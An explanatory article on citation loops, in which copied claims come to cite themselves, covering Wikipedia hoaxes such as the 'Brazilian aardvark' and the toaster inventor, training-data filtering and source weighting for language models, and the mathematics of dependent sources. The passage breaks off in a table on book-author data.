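# Citation loops and AI-generated text: how signals of source reliability come to confirm themselves

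## Reliability signals and how they become circular

A reliability signal is anything observable that a person or a program uses to judge whether a source is right, such as a citation, a link, agreement with other sources, a rating, or a named author. Readers use these signals to decide whether to believe a web page, search engines use them to order results, and companies that train language models use them to choose training text. The signals help as long as they carry information from outside the claim they support, but sometimes they only repeat the claim. For example, a newspaper may copy a sentence from Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia editor may then cite the newspaper as the source for that sentence. Language models have made such loops easier to produce, and developers train the same models on web text that contains them.

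### Why signals stand in for checking

People can rarely check claims directly, because they believe far more than one person could examine and much of the evidence takes years of training to understand. Hardwig (1985) wrote in *Epistemic Dependence* that "intellect is too small and life too short". Few people check the evidence even when it is linked. Piccardi (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged a month of interactions with the reference links in English Wikipedia and found about one click per 300 page views. Clicks were more common on short and low-quality articles, which suggests that people follow references more to find missing information than to check an article's claims.

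People judge a claim by its source. *Virtual lab coats*, a paper on verified credentials in social media, lists five shortcuts that Metzger and colleagues identified: reputation (is the source familiar?), endorsement (do others approve of it?), consistency (do other sources agree?), expectancy violation (does the page look unprofessional?) and persuasive intent (is it selling something?). A reader can apply all five without any first-hand evidence about the claim. The meta-analysis *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* describes source credibility as one of the most robust predictors of whether people find a message credible, but this finding doesn't show how often they are correct.

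A program that ranks billions of pages can't telephone an archive either, but it can count and look things up. The main signals available to it are these:

- Citations, where one document names another as support. Wikipedia footnotes and scholarly reference lists both work this way.
- Links. Many ranking methods treat a link as a vote for the page it points to, and give more to votes from pages that have many votes themselves.
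- Agreement between sources.
- Domain ratings, which put one number on a whole website. The open dataset *CRED-1* (2026) takes at least half the weight of each rating from a category such as "reliable", "mixed" or "conspiracy". The rest comes from another published rating, a count of fact-checked claims, the site's popularity and its age. Much of a rating, in other words, can consist of earlier ratings.
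- Bylines, especially with credentials attached.
- Identifiers. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code that a publisher registers for an article. It shows that someone registered a record, and people tend to read more into it than that.

A source weight is a number that sets how much a source's statements count in a ranking, a vote or a training objective. Some systems compute it from the signals above, while in others a designer picks it.

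### Independent sources and circular reporting

Agreement between sources means most when the sources are independent, meaning that their errors do not cause one another or come from a shared origin. Two bystanders who saw the same collision are independent until they discuss it. Two rival newspapers that printed the same press release are not independent on what it claims, but they may be independent on a trial to which each sent a reporter, so independence has to be judged for each claim rather than for each outlet. Two chatbots trained on the same web archive may agree on an error only because the archive contains it.

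In circular reporting, one origin appears to be several independent confirmations. Citogenesis is the Wikipedia form of it: a publication copies an unsourced Wikipedia claim, and Wikipedia then cites the publication for that claim. The word comes from xkcd's *Citogenesis*, a strip that Randall Munroe drew for his web comic in 2011. His four steps, with an invented bridge in an invented town, go like this:

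1. In March a student adds to the Wikipedia article on the Marrowick Bridge that locals call it "the Widow". They don't, and the sentence has no footnote.
2. In June a reporter at the *Marrowick Courier* has an hour to write about repairs to the bridge. She looks at Wikipedia and writes "the bridge, known locally as the Widow", without saying where she got it.
3. In July a reader doubts the nickname and flags it. An editor searches the web, finds the *Courier* and adds it as a footnote.
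4. A travel guide and a book on river crossings repeat the nickname, since it now has a newspaper behind it. Editors add both, and the sentence ends up with three footnotes.

A reader who follows the footnotes will find the words in the *Courier*. Only the dates reveal the loop, because the edit came three months before the article. Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids editors to cite Wikipedia, its mirrors or publications that rely on its material. The editor in July broke that rule in good faith, since the *Courier* did not name its source. The nickname could have been genuine. A loop adds no evidence for or against a claim, so counting it as three confirmations does harm.

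### How a language model meets sources

Developers choose which pages a model is trained on, and a search step may supply more pages when the model answers a question. Either stage can give some sources more weight than others.

Training starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and stores what it fetches. Many open training sets begin with the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit. No crawler can fetch everything, so Common Crawl has to choose what to fetch. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) reports that Common Crawl relies mainly on harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links it takes to reach a host (roughly, a website) from the rest of the web. Ostendorff simulated a crawl with room for a tenth of the pages. Picking hosts by centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as picking at random,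 depending on which classifier defined quality. A page counted as high-quality if the classifier predicted it would be useful for training, whether or not its content was true.

Quality filtering comes next, and it removes most of the crawled documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a process that began with 252.6 billion of them. A blocklist of web addresses and simple rules about length, symbols, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each remaining document for quality. About 3.2 billion web documents, or one in eighty of those crawled, reached the final mix.

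Removing copies is a partial defence against circular reporting. Ten sites that reprint the *Courier* word for word are reduced to one document, but a travel guide that tells the same story in its own words remains. Some developers also want to keep the number of copies as information. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline that records how often each document occurs and uses the count as one of many quality signals, so copying a document raises its standing. The developers used the count because frequent documents tended to be better in their tests.

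A quality classifier's standard of good text depends on its training examples. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia cites from random ones, and discarded the crawled pages that failed. Once Wikipedia cites the *Courier* story, the story can become one of the examples of good text. Many newer filters are trained to imitate scores that a large language model gave to sample pages. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. Average scores rose under all three filters tested, and roughly 5 to 7% of the pages that had failed at a common pass mark now passed. Human raters scored a sample of 100 documents 0.77 points lower, on average, than the language model did, although the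 researchers had picked the sample from the pages whose scores changed most after rewriting. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes filter models that grade each document on several qualities, including factual accuracy. Those grades are based only on the text and the models' earlier training, without checking any archive.

During pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens. The simplest way to give a source more weight at this stage is to repeat it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3's training passed through Wikipedia 3.4 times and filtered crawl text 0.44 times, so a given sentence from Wikipedia counted nearly eight times as much as one from the crawl. *Olmo 3* reports less than one full pass through Wikipedia. The developers instead weight web text by the classifier's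 score, and in the report's example they discard the bottom 40% and repeat the top 5% seven times.

Both are rough versions of a source-weighted objective, in which text from sources judged more reliable counts for more in training. They are rough because they judge usefulness or style more than reliability. *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) comes closer in form because it scores every page by its host's position in the web's network of links. An even mix of central and peripheral hosts averaged 41.4% on 23 tests, compared with 39.8% for uniform sampling. Centrality is not the same as accuracy, since facebook.com scores eight times as high as English Wikipedia in the paper's examples of central hosts.

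Filtering may turn out to be unnecessary. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models with 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on an unfiltered pool of crawl text than on any of five filtered versions, given enough training steps. The pool was small, about 670 million tokens, and general performance is weak evidence of which false claims a model picks up. But if the result holds at full scale, developers will have less reason to weight sources during filtering, and more of the sorting will happen at later stages.

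The last stage is retrieval. An AI search engine retrieves web pages and writes an answer that cites them, so it has to rank the pages, and a source weight is easy to add to the ranking. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each page's similarity to the question by a fixed number for its type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The paper acknowledges that these numbers are assumptions. *MIRAGE* (2026), a method for keeping misinformation out of long answers, gives more weight to agreement between pages than to trust in a site. The first independent page that supports a claim adds 0.69 to its score, while moving a site from the lowest trust level to the highest adds at most 0.35. The score therefore depends heavily on which pages count as independent. The *Courier*, the guide and the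 book would count as three supporters unless the system could trace them to one edit.

### Three loops

Text from language models ends up on the web, where later crawls can collect it. Reliability signals can therefore become circular in more than one way, and each way needs its own name because evidence for one is not evidence for another.

In a claim loop, a particular claim ends up being used as evidence for itself. The Widow is a claim loop that involves no AI. An AI search engine can lengthen it by finding the three footnoted sources and writing a confident sentence about the nickname, which a blogger then quotes.

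In a corpus loop, AI-generated text enters the indexes and training sets that later models use. This can happen without any single claim returning to its original source. The basic measure is the contamination rate, the share of AI-generated documents in a pool, in the retrieved results or among the cited sources. Researchers usually estimate it with an AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether a model wrote a text, so the detector's mistakes affect the estimate. Developers also add model-written text on purpose, and they know which text it is, unlike the AI-generated text that a crawl collects without labels. *Olmo 3* labels as synthetic more than half of its 100-billion-token mix for "midtraining", a shorter training phase after pretraining.

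Scholarship has its own corpus loop. A language model may produce a ghost reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. If several papers print it, a scholarly index may create a citation-only entry, a record that exists only because other papers list the work. The next author who searches for the reference will then find that entry. Real papers can also be caught in a loop. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), which covers eleven models from three vendors, studies a loop in which the models stay the same. They favour certain papers, those papers gain citations, and citations become more unevenly distributed in the catalogue from which the models choose next.

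A score loop forms when someone estimates a source weight, or reliability score, from data that the score has already shaped. Suppose a rating service checks the *Courier* against Wikipedia and the travel guide, finds that it agrees with both, and raises its rating. Its stories then count for more, more writers copy them, and at the next check it agrees with even more sources. The conditions for such a loop exist at Common Crawl, which computes centrality from links found in its own crawls and then uses centrality to steer the next one. The strength of the effect is unclear, and Ostendorff found almost no correlation between how fully Common Crawl covers a host and the quality of its pages. Learned ratings could strengthen the loop. *CrediBench* (2025) predicts the credibility of web domains from links, page text and changes over time, and raises accuracy on a yes-or-no version of the task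 from 56% to 85%. If search engines acted on such predictions, highly rated sites would become more visible and gain new links, which would then feed into the next round of predictions.

The problem is older than the web. One theory of testimony holds that people may trust what others tell them because, in their experience, it has mostly been right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the classic objection that confirming what Ali said may require relying on Bill, whose word then needs confirming too. Breaking a score loop requires information from outside it. Anchor claims provide this because someone established their truth without using the sources being judged. One example is the date on the bridge's building contract in the town archive. A source weight fitted to anchor claims can still be wrong, but agreement among copyists can't inflate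 it.

### Accident and manufacture

Some citation loops form by accident, but people also build them deliberately. Marketers use the term "trading up the chain" for planting a claim on a small blog, waiting for a larger outlet to quote it, and then citing the larger outlet. A content farm, which is a site or network that mass-produces pages for traffic, advertising or influence, can supply several signals of reliability at once. Its sites link to each other, agree with each other and carry the names of authors who may not exist. Most content farms now write with AI, so each extra apparent confirmation costs them almost nothing.

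Accidental errors and manufactured claims look alike to a reader, but they respond differently to source weights. Hurried reporters make about as many mistakes whether or not a search engine trusts their newspaper. People who manufacture claims target the sources that get the most weight, so a signal may test well on accidental errors and fail soon after people learn that it counts. The incentive can be large. Under the fixed weights in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, an AI-written page that passes for established news has its weight multiplied by two and a half.

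## Documented loops between Wikipedia, the press and books

Real claims have gone through the same four steps as the invented claim about the Marrowick Bridge. Anyone can date these cases closely because Wikipedia keeps an article's past versions and the time of each edit. Most began as a joke or mistake by one person who was not trying to mislead the press.

### From a joke to a footnote

On 12 July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York City, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". According to Wikipedia's *Brazilian aardvark*, an article about the hoax, the nickname was a private joke from a trip to the Iguaçu Falls, where he and his brother had mistaken coatis for aardvarks.

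Nearly two years later, on 21 June 2010, several British newspapers ran stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain. The Independent gave "Brazilian aardvark" as another name for the coati. Metro treated the nickname as a type of animal, describing coatis as "a kind of Brazilian aardvark", and The Daily Telegraph put Brazilian aardvarks in its headline. The papers were covering the same news and the name had a single origin, so their agreement was weaker evidence for the name than it might seem.

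In a May 2014 New Yorker article about Breves, Eric Randall pointed out that the coati article later cited the Telegraph story as proof of the nickname. By then the nickname had lasted about six years, according to The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's own newspaper. It had also reached hundreds of websites and several books from university presses. The entry for *Brazilian aardvark* in Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers, quotes a local newspaper's 2013 headline about a coati that escaped in the English town of Marlow: "Brazilian aardvark on the loose".

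A loop in Germany took days instead of years. On Sunday 8 February 2009, the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became economics minister, someone added "Wilhelm" to the list of forenames in his Wikipedia entry. Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself*, posted two days later, shows the extra name between Philipp and Franz. The tabloid Bild mocked the list, asking whether readers had to remember it. Frontline Club's *The Business of the Baron* names Bild and Spiegel Online among the publications fooled by the edit. Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009) recounts that one editor then removed the false name and another restored it, citing one of the press stories. The article appeared on 12 February, so the loop took at most four days.

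The hoaxer had already confessed by then, in a guest commentary for BILDblog, a site that criticises the German press. The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media* quotes the hoaxer's motive, "I asked myself if anyone would notice". The Irish Times' *German political names take long and short routes to power* attributes the hoax to an unknown joker. These reports do not amount to five independent confirmations, because The Local relies on the BILDblog commentary for the hoaxer's account and Frontline Club credits the same site for its picture of the Bild page. The edit history is stronger evidence because it records when "Wilhelm" was added and does not depend on anyone's account.

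The British comedian Dave Gorman was himself the subject of a loop, and described it in a television routine. An editor pasted a transcript of the routine into the talk page (the discussion page) of Wikipedia's *List of citogenesis incidents*. The steps were these:

1. In January 2014 an anonymous editor wrote that Gorman had taken a break from stand-up for a sponsored hitchhike around the Pacific Rim.
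2. In September 2014 The Northern Echo, a regional newspaper, repeated this as fact in a friendly piece about his show.
3. Gorman looked himself up to check a date, found the claim, and wrote on Twitter that he had never made the trip. Someone soon deleted the sentence.
4. A couple of days later someone restored it, with a footnote to The Northern Echo.

The comedian may have embellished this story, but an editor who looked into it confirmed the dates of the edit and the article, and found no source older than the article.

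In both the Gorman and Guttenberg cases, an editor added the footnote because someone had challenged the claim. Until then, readers could see that the claim had no source. Deleting it prompted another editor to look for one, and by then newspapers had copied the claim and could be cited for it. If an editor had deleted either claim before a newspaper copied it, it would probably have stayed out of the article.

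### A biography built from its own coverage

On 6 February 2012 a university lecturer in England warned his class against using Wikipedia as a source, giving the example of a friend who had named himself on the site as the inventor of the toaster. One of the students, Alex, opened the article and replaced that false name with the name of his own friend Alan MacMasters, who was sitting next to him. He wrote that MacMasters had made the first toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, a November 2022 report that draws on interviews with both students, describes what happened next.

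The Daily Mirror soon listed MacMasters's toaster among the great British inventions. In February 2013 Alex created a separate Wikipedia article about MacMasters, illustrated with a photograph of himself that he had edited to look Victorian. According to Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting*, the article came to say that MacMasters lived from 1865 to 1927, studied at the University of Edinburgh and had a drunken epiphany. Alex also credited him with helping to develop lighting for the London Underground. When the media picked up one of these details, Alex told the BBC, "I would cite them, and they would become fact." He told Wikipediocracy, a forum that scrutinises Wikipedia, that other editors had added many of the embellishments.

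Unlike the loops about a nickname or a forename, this one kept growing. Each new detail could lead to new coverage, and that coverage supported an article to which more details could be added. More than a dozen books in several languages named MacMasters as the inventor. The Scottish government's Brand Scotland website used the electric toaster as an example of national inventiveness, and a primary school held a day of activities in his memory. In 2018 his name was on the Bank of England's list of 989 eligible candidates for the new £50 note, though the Bank dropped him after further checks.

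In July 2022 a teacher in Kent mentioned the article in class. Adam, a 15-year-old pupil, thought someone had edited the photograph. He posted his suspicion on Reddit, where several people replied that they had used the picture in school presentations. He did not yet know that the inventor was fictional. The post reached Wikipediocracy, and within a day Wikipedia's editors had nominated the article for deletion. It was labelled a hoax within a week, and in September the editors redirected the title to a page about hoaxes.

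The article's many footnotes held up for nine years because the cited books and newspapers did contain its claims. A careful viewer, however, could judge the photograph without trusting any source. To find out who did make the first toaster, the BBC's reporter asked collectors and museum curators, who pointed to Frank Shailor. In 1909 he applied, on behalf of General Electric, for the first patent on a commercially successful model.

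### What survives correction

An error on Wikipedia can become harder to remove once a respected source repeats it. In 2009 a Wikipedia editor gave the release year of the Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch, as 1991, and the BBC repeated the date in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the year was 1989, but Wikipedia editors usually treat the BBC as a reliable secondary source, so the wrong date was hard to remove. In 2019 the American television station KSNV reported on the loop, and editors then restored 1989, citing its report.

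An error can be easier to correct when one office controls the fact. Since 2012 Wikipedia's list of harvest festivals had included Ysolo, an eggplant harvest festival in Tirana, Albania, that was apparently a hoax. A blog copied the entry in November 2013, and from there the name seems to have reached the official list of names for features on the dwarf planet Ceres, some of which are named after harvests. A mountain near the north pole of Ceres became Ysolo Mons. Mark Dominus traced the name back and posted his findings on the talk page of Wikipedia's list on 25 November 2016. The US Geological Survey changed the name to Yamor Mons on 7 December. When Dominus reported the agency's email to him, an editor replied that the email was not a reliable source. Another editor then found the correction on the agency's website, which satisfied Wikipedia's rules, but conceded that the evidence for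 the copying was good but not absolute proof.

A false claim about what something is called can become true if people start using the name. In January 2006, an anonymous editor of French Wikipedia gave the title *cristallogène* to an article on the column of the periodic table that contains carbon and silicon. An editor of the English Wiktionary added "crystallogen" in June 2012. A Wikipedia editor called Double sharp assumed that the term had proper references somewhere offline, and in September 2012 made it a redirect to the main article on the column. Papers from 2013 to 2015 and a technical book used the term. When Double sharp traced its history in 2018, the only use found from before 2012 was a patent from 2009–2010, which might have taken the word from the French article. Double sharp regretted having taken part, but concluded that the word now did mean those elements.

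"Fluffle", supposedly a northern Canadian word for a group of rabbits, has a similar history. An editor added it to Wikipedia in 2007, someone removed it in 2010, and it returned in 2015 with a source from 2011. In 2023, the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit. By then, it had appeared in books for years. These later uses are good evidence that people say "fluffle" today, but not that northern Canadians said it before 2007. A program that counts matching sources would treat them as support for both claims.

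Deleting a claim from Wikipedia does not remove copies of it elsewhere. In 2018 an editor on the list's talk page asked whether articles should warn readers about misinformation that had already spread from them. The example was Sir Malcolm Thornhill, whom several books and many web pages credit with making the first cardboard box. If editors delete the claim without explanation, the next person to look him up will find the books without learning why to distrust them.

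### When machines do the copying

None of the incidents that editors describe on that talk page up to January 2024 began with a chatbot, though one editor warned in 2018 that people would use artificial intelligence to slant articles. The nearest well-documented case, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", also began without a chatbot, and outside Wikipedia. The phrase looks like the name of a laboratory technique but is meaningless. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, it came from an error in digitising scientific texts from the 1950s, and a translation mistake reinforced it in papers published in 2017 and 2019. In 2025 researchers found several large language models reproducing it, possibly because they had learned it from Common Crawl.

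An author who asks one of those models for help may now receive the phrase in fluent English and publish it where a later crawl will find it. The models can thus keep the error in circulation, though they did not start it. The link to Common Crawl is inferred from the models' output, which is weaker evidence than a dated edit followed by a dated newspaper article.

The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia shows how a language can be exposed to a corpus loop. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, who managed the edition, had found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of its articles. Many had pasted in the output of machine translators, which handle the language badly. Wehr deleted most of the articles, and in 2025 Wikipedia's language committee agreed to close the edition. Developers of translation systems and language models train on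 Wikipedia because it can be one of the largest collections of online text in a small language. Bad Greenlandic translations can then train the next system, whose users may paste its output into Wikipedia again.

A few thousand bad pages would be a tiny share of the billions in English, but they can be a large part of all the text available in Greenlandic. Few readers are able to object to them. It is harder to establish how much damage the loop has done, because tracing a bad sentence into a machine translator and back out would require training data that companies rarely publish.

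### Why nobody checked

The false claims in these cases are small. A wrong forename or release year for a watch changes nothing else in the article, so it doesn't contradict anything the reader already knows. The subject can be well known. Guttenberg was on the front pages and toasters are familiar to everyone, but few people could recite Guttenberg's forenames or name the toaster's inventor. Gorman made the same point in his routine by describing a Wikipedia page that called the comedian Bobby Davro the inventor of Bovril, a meat extract. Anyone could tell that this was a joke, whereas a sponsored hitchhike is something a comedian might do.

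Checking would also have taken more effort than the detail seemed to be worth. Alex told the BBC that someone who gets the inventor of the toaster wrong might lose a point in a pub quiz. He thought that was harmless, and a hurried reporter might likewise decide the detail was too minor to check.

A claim can spread even when the article contains a reason to doubt it. In 2019, editors of the Wikipedia article on the American politician Ilhan Omar discussed two figures that could not both be right, a birth year of 1981 and an age of 17 in 2000. Several news outlets had printed both figures without noticing the contradiction. The wrong year nearly returned to Wikipedia with those outlets cited as sources, but one of the original sources issued a correction in time.

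A loop can also start with mistakes by editors who are trying to improve an article. In March 2023 an editor working on the article about the film *Joker: Folie à Deux* correctly reported filming at a former hospital in Belleville, New Jersey, but linked to a different hospital, in Cedar Grove. In April another editor, apparently relying on the link, wrote in the introduction that filming had taken place in Cedar Grove. Entertainment sites repeated the claim until an editor removed it from the article in January 2024. They could not have guessed that it came from a misplaced link.

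Such an error seems to be confirmed when a publication copies it without naming the source. The Northern Echo did not write "according to Wikipedia", so it seemed to have found the fact for itself. If it had named Wikipedia, the editor who restored the claim about the hitchhike would have had to notice that the sourcing was circular.

### How often it happens

These cases show that citation loops exist, that they can form within days, and that they can pass through books and government bodies. They don't show how often loops occur, because a loop is documented only when someone exposes it. The hoaxers behind "Wilhelm" and the toaster talked about what they had done, and Gorman could deny a claim about his own life. A false detail about someone long dead, added by an editor who never mentions it again, would be much harder to expose.

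The list of incidents also contains cases that may not be loops. In 2016 an editor proposed that every entry should link to the first unsourced version of the claim, the publication that copied it, and the version of the article that cited the publication. In 2020 another editor suspected that most entries lacked the last link and were just hoaxes that outsiders had repeated. Editors also disagree about what belongs on the list. In 2023 the person who had added the term "Dunning–Kruger effect" to Wikipedia in 2005 objected to its inclusion because he had copied it from his own 2002 post on another site. Another editor replied that Wikipedia need not have been first. Counting the entries would therefore miss an unknown number of real loops and might include some false ones.

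Studies of hoaxes give a better idea of how many false claims last long enough for someone to copy them. Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec examined more than 20,000 hoax articles in *Disinformation on the Web* (2016). Editors flagged about 90% of them within an hour of first reviewing them, while about 1% lasted more than a year. In one test, people shown a hoax next to a genuine article picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that also used links from other articles and the creator's editing history, among other information, reached 86%. So editors flag most hoaxes before a journalist is likely to see them, and the few that remain look genuine to readers.

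These figures cover only whole articles that someone eventually found to be hoaxes. A false forename in a true biography may be harder to spot. The Signpost (2020) reports that an article on Mustelodon, an invented prehistoric mammal, lasted 14 years and 9 months before editors deleted it in August 2020. It broke the record for the longest-surviving hoax, held by an article on *The Gates of Saturn*, a fictitious television show, which had lasted 14 years and 5 months before editors discovered it that same month.

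## What agreement is worth when sources copy one another

Three footnotes look like better support for "the Widow" than one, and they would be if the three sources were independent. Probability theory lets us calculate how much difference independence makes, including when sources copy some claims and check others, or make the same mistake without copying.

### Counting in odds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 4 to 1 mean that a claim is four times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of 80%. Each report multiplies the odds by a factor:

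new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose a newspaper would print a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Seeing the claim in print multiplies the odds that it is true by 80/20, or 4. A reader who starts at even odds reaches 4 to 1 after one such newspaper prints it, 16 to 1 after two independent ones do, and 1024 to 1 after five.

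When sources copy one another, both chances must be worked out given the reports the reader has already seen. Once the first newspaper has printed a claim, a site that reprints everything in that newspaper will carry the claim whether it is true or false, so the site's factor is 1. One newspaper and four such sites therefore leave the odds at 4 to 1. A reader who treats them as five independent sources gets odds of 1,024 to 1, which is 256 times too high.

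Most copying is partial. If each of the four sites copies the newspaper half the time and does its own, equally reliable reporting the other half, it will carry the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 60% if it is false. Each site then contributes a factor of 1.5, and all five sources together give odds of about 20 to 1. Even pure copying can add evidence if the copier checks first. An editor who reprints every true story but only half of the false ones contributes a factor of 2. The *Courier* reporter's story added no evidence because she checked nothing, but readers can't tell that from the story itself.

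### The effective number of sources

A similar calculation works for estimates. Say that n sources each estimate a number, such as the year a bridge opened. Their errors all have the same variance v, and any two errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the n estimates then has a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, whereas the average of m independent estimates has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

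m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty sources with r = 0.3 are worth about three independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation r | 5 sources | 20 sources | Limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits on what dependent sources can add when their errors are normally distributed, and called those limits "remarkably low". Twenty independent reports that each multiply the odds by 4 would take even odds to about a trillion to one. If the reports' errors were normally distributed with a pairwise correlation of r = 0.3, the same twenty reports would take even odds to only about 64 to 1, as three independent reports would.

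The formula describes a plain average, in which every source counts equally. If a set of twenty contains eleven independent sources and nine exact copies of one of them, the average correlation between pairs is 0.24, and the formula gives an effective number of 3.6. But someone who knows which nine are the copies can discard them and keep all eleven independent sources, so much of the loss comes from not knowing which sources are copies.

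### How sensible people count one report many times

People can repeat an error even when each of them reasons correctly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagined a queue of people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint that is right with probability p, and can see what the people in front chose but not their hints.

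The first person follows her hint. If the second person's hint agrees with her choice, he does the same. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt. The third person then adopts even if her own hint is negative, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. Since she would have adopted either way, her choice gives the fourth person no new information, so he and everyone behind him face the same decision she did. This is called an informational cascade, and only something from outside the queue can end it.

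Suppose each hint is right 80% of the time, so that it multiplies the odds of the answer it favors by 4. By the paper's formulas, there is an 84% chance that a cascade has begun after only two people, and one cascade in seven is wrong. A person who relied only on her own hint would be wrong one time in five. An endless queue therefore does only a little better than its first member, even though its members' combined hints would settle the question.

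Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an extreme example. A hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and everyone knows beforehand that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of them have a hint that favours B, but the one whose hint favours A arrives first and chooses A. For the second person the two hints cancel out, so she goes by the 51% and chooses A. Everyone else follows for the same reason. If the second person had followed her own hint, the third would have learned from her choice and gone to B, and the rest would have followed. Banerjee concludes that a group can do better if its first few members can't see one another's choices.

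People in these queues weigh the evidence correctly. With 80% hints and two early adopters, the third and the thousandth person both put the odds that adopting is right at 6 to 1 before looking at their own hints, because the thousandth knows that the choices in between add no information. An outsider who mistook a thousand adoptions for a thousand independent judgements would be far more confident than anyone in the queue.

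Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a small amount of new public information can reverse it. One television report led to the correction of the Casio watch's release date after ten years, although Wikipedia's preference for secondary sources had also kept the error in place. Cascades are also less of a danger if people can see the hints behind earlier choices as well as the choices themselves, since contrary hints then add up. A reporter who says where she got a nickname gives her readers this kind of information.

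*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) examines this kind of miscounting. People have persuasion bias when they fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. For example, Ana reads a claim and tells Ben and Carla, who both tell Dev. Dev starts at even odds and treats the two reports as independent, each multiplying the odds by 4, so he reaches 16 to 1. Later he mentions the claim to Ana, who takes his confidence as new support for it. To avoid the mistake, Dev would have to know that Ben and Carla both heard the claim from Ana. In a larger group he would need a map of every conversation, so even sensible people make this mistake. DeMarzo and colleagues show that a person's influence on the group then depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. On the web, a Wikipedia article that hundreds of sites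 copy is like a very well-connected person.

### Finding copies by their shared mistakes

Websites seldom identify what they have copied, so a program has to infer it. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) discusses false reports that spread through many sources, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs. A companion paper, *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009), describes how to detect copying by comparing the information in the sources.

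Their method relies on a question having one right answer and many wrong ones. If two guidebooks give the correct year for a bridge, their writers may each have looked it up. If both give the same wrong year, one writer probably copied the other, or both copied a third.

The size of this effect follows from the values the researchers assumed in their main test: a source is wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries. Two independent sources then give the same correct answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer only 0.04% of the time. If one copies the other, they share a correct answer 77% of the time and a wrong one 16% of the time. So each shared correct answer multiplies the odds that one copied the other by just 1.2, while each shared mistake multiplies them by 400. Each disagreement divides them by 5.

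A difficulty is that the program doesn't know in advance which answers are mistakes. It gets round this by going back and forth:

1. It compares every pair of sources and estimates the probability that one copies the other, allowing for each shared answer to be either true or false.
2. It counts the votes for each answer, with a discount for likely copies. If three sources agree and each pair has a 40% chance of being linked, they get 1, 0.68 and 0.46 votes, or 2.14 in total.
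3. It takes the winning answers as true and estimates the copying again, since it can now separate shared mistakes from shared truths.
4. It repeats the count until the answers stop changing.

In the paper's example, five databases list the employers of five researchers. The first database is right about all of them. The fourth and fifth are error-prone copies of the third, and these three outvote the correct answer for three researchers. After one round, the program also assigns a probability of 0.87 to copying between the first two databases, because they agree on three employers. Once it has provisional answers, it counts those three entries as correct, and the probability falls to 0.18. The probability of copying among the other three databases stays high because they share mistakes. The program now gets the employers of four researchers right. For the fifth, the answer shared by the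 three linked databases still wins with 1.25 votes, while two other answers get one vote each.

An extended version settles that last case by also estimating how accurate each source is and giving accurate sources more weight. Accuracy also helps show who copied whom. If sources A and B share entries that are about as accurate as the rest of A but not the rest of B, then B probably copied from A.

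The basic version of the method assumes that all independent sources are equally accurate and all wrong answers are equally likely, so a popular misconception can look like copying. It also assumes that a source's errors on different questions are unrelated, that copying between two sources doesn't depend on copying between other pairs, and that sources never copy one another in a circle. When Dong and colleagues violated several of these assumptions in simulations, the share of correct answers changed by at most 0.02.

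Their main test used listings from 877 online bookstores for 1,263 computer science books. The stores often disagreed about who wrote a book. The researchers checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| Plain voting | 71% |
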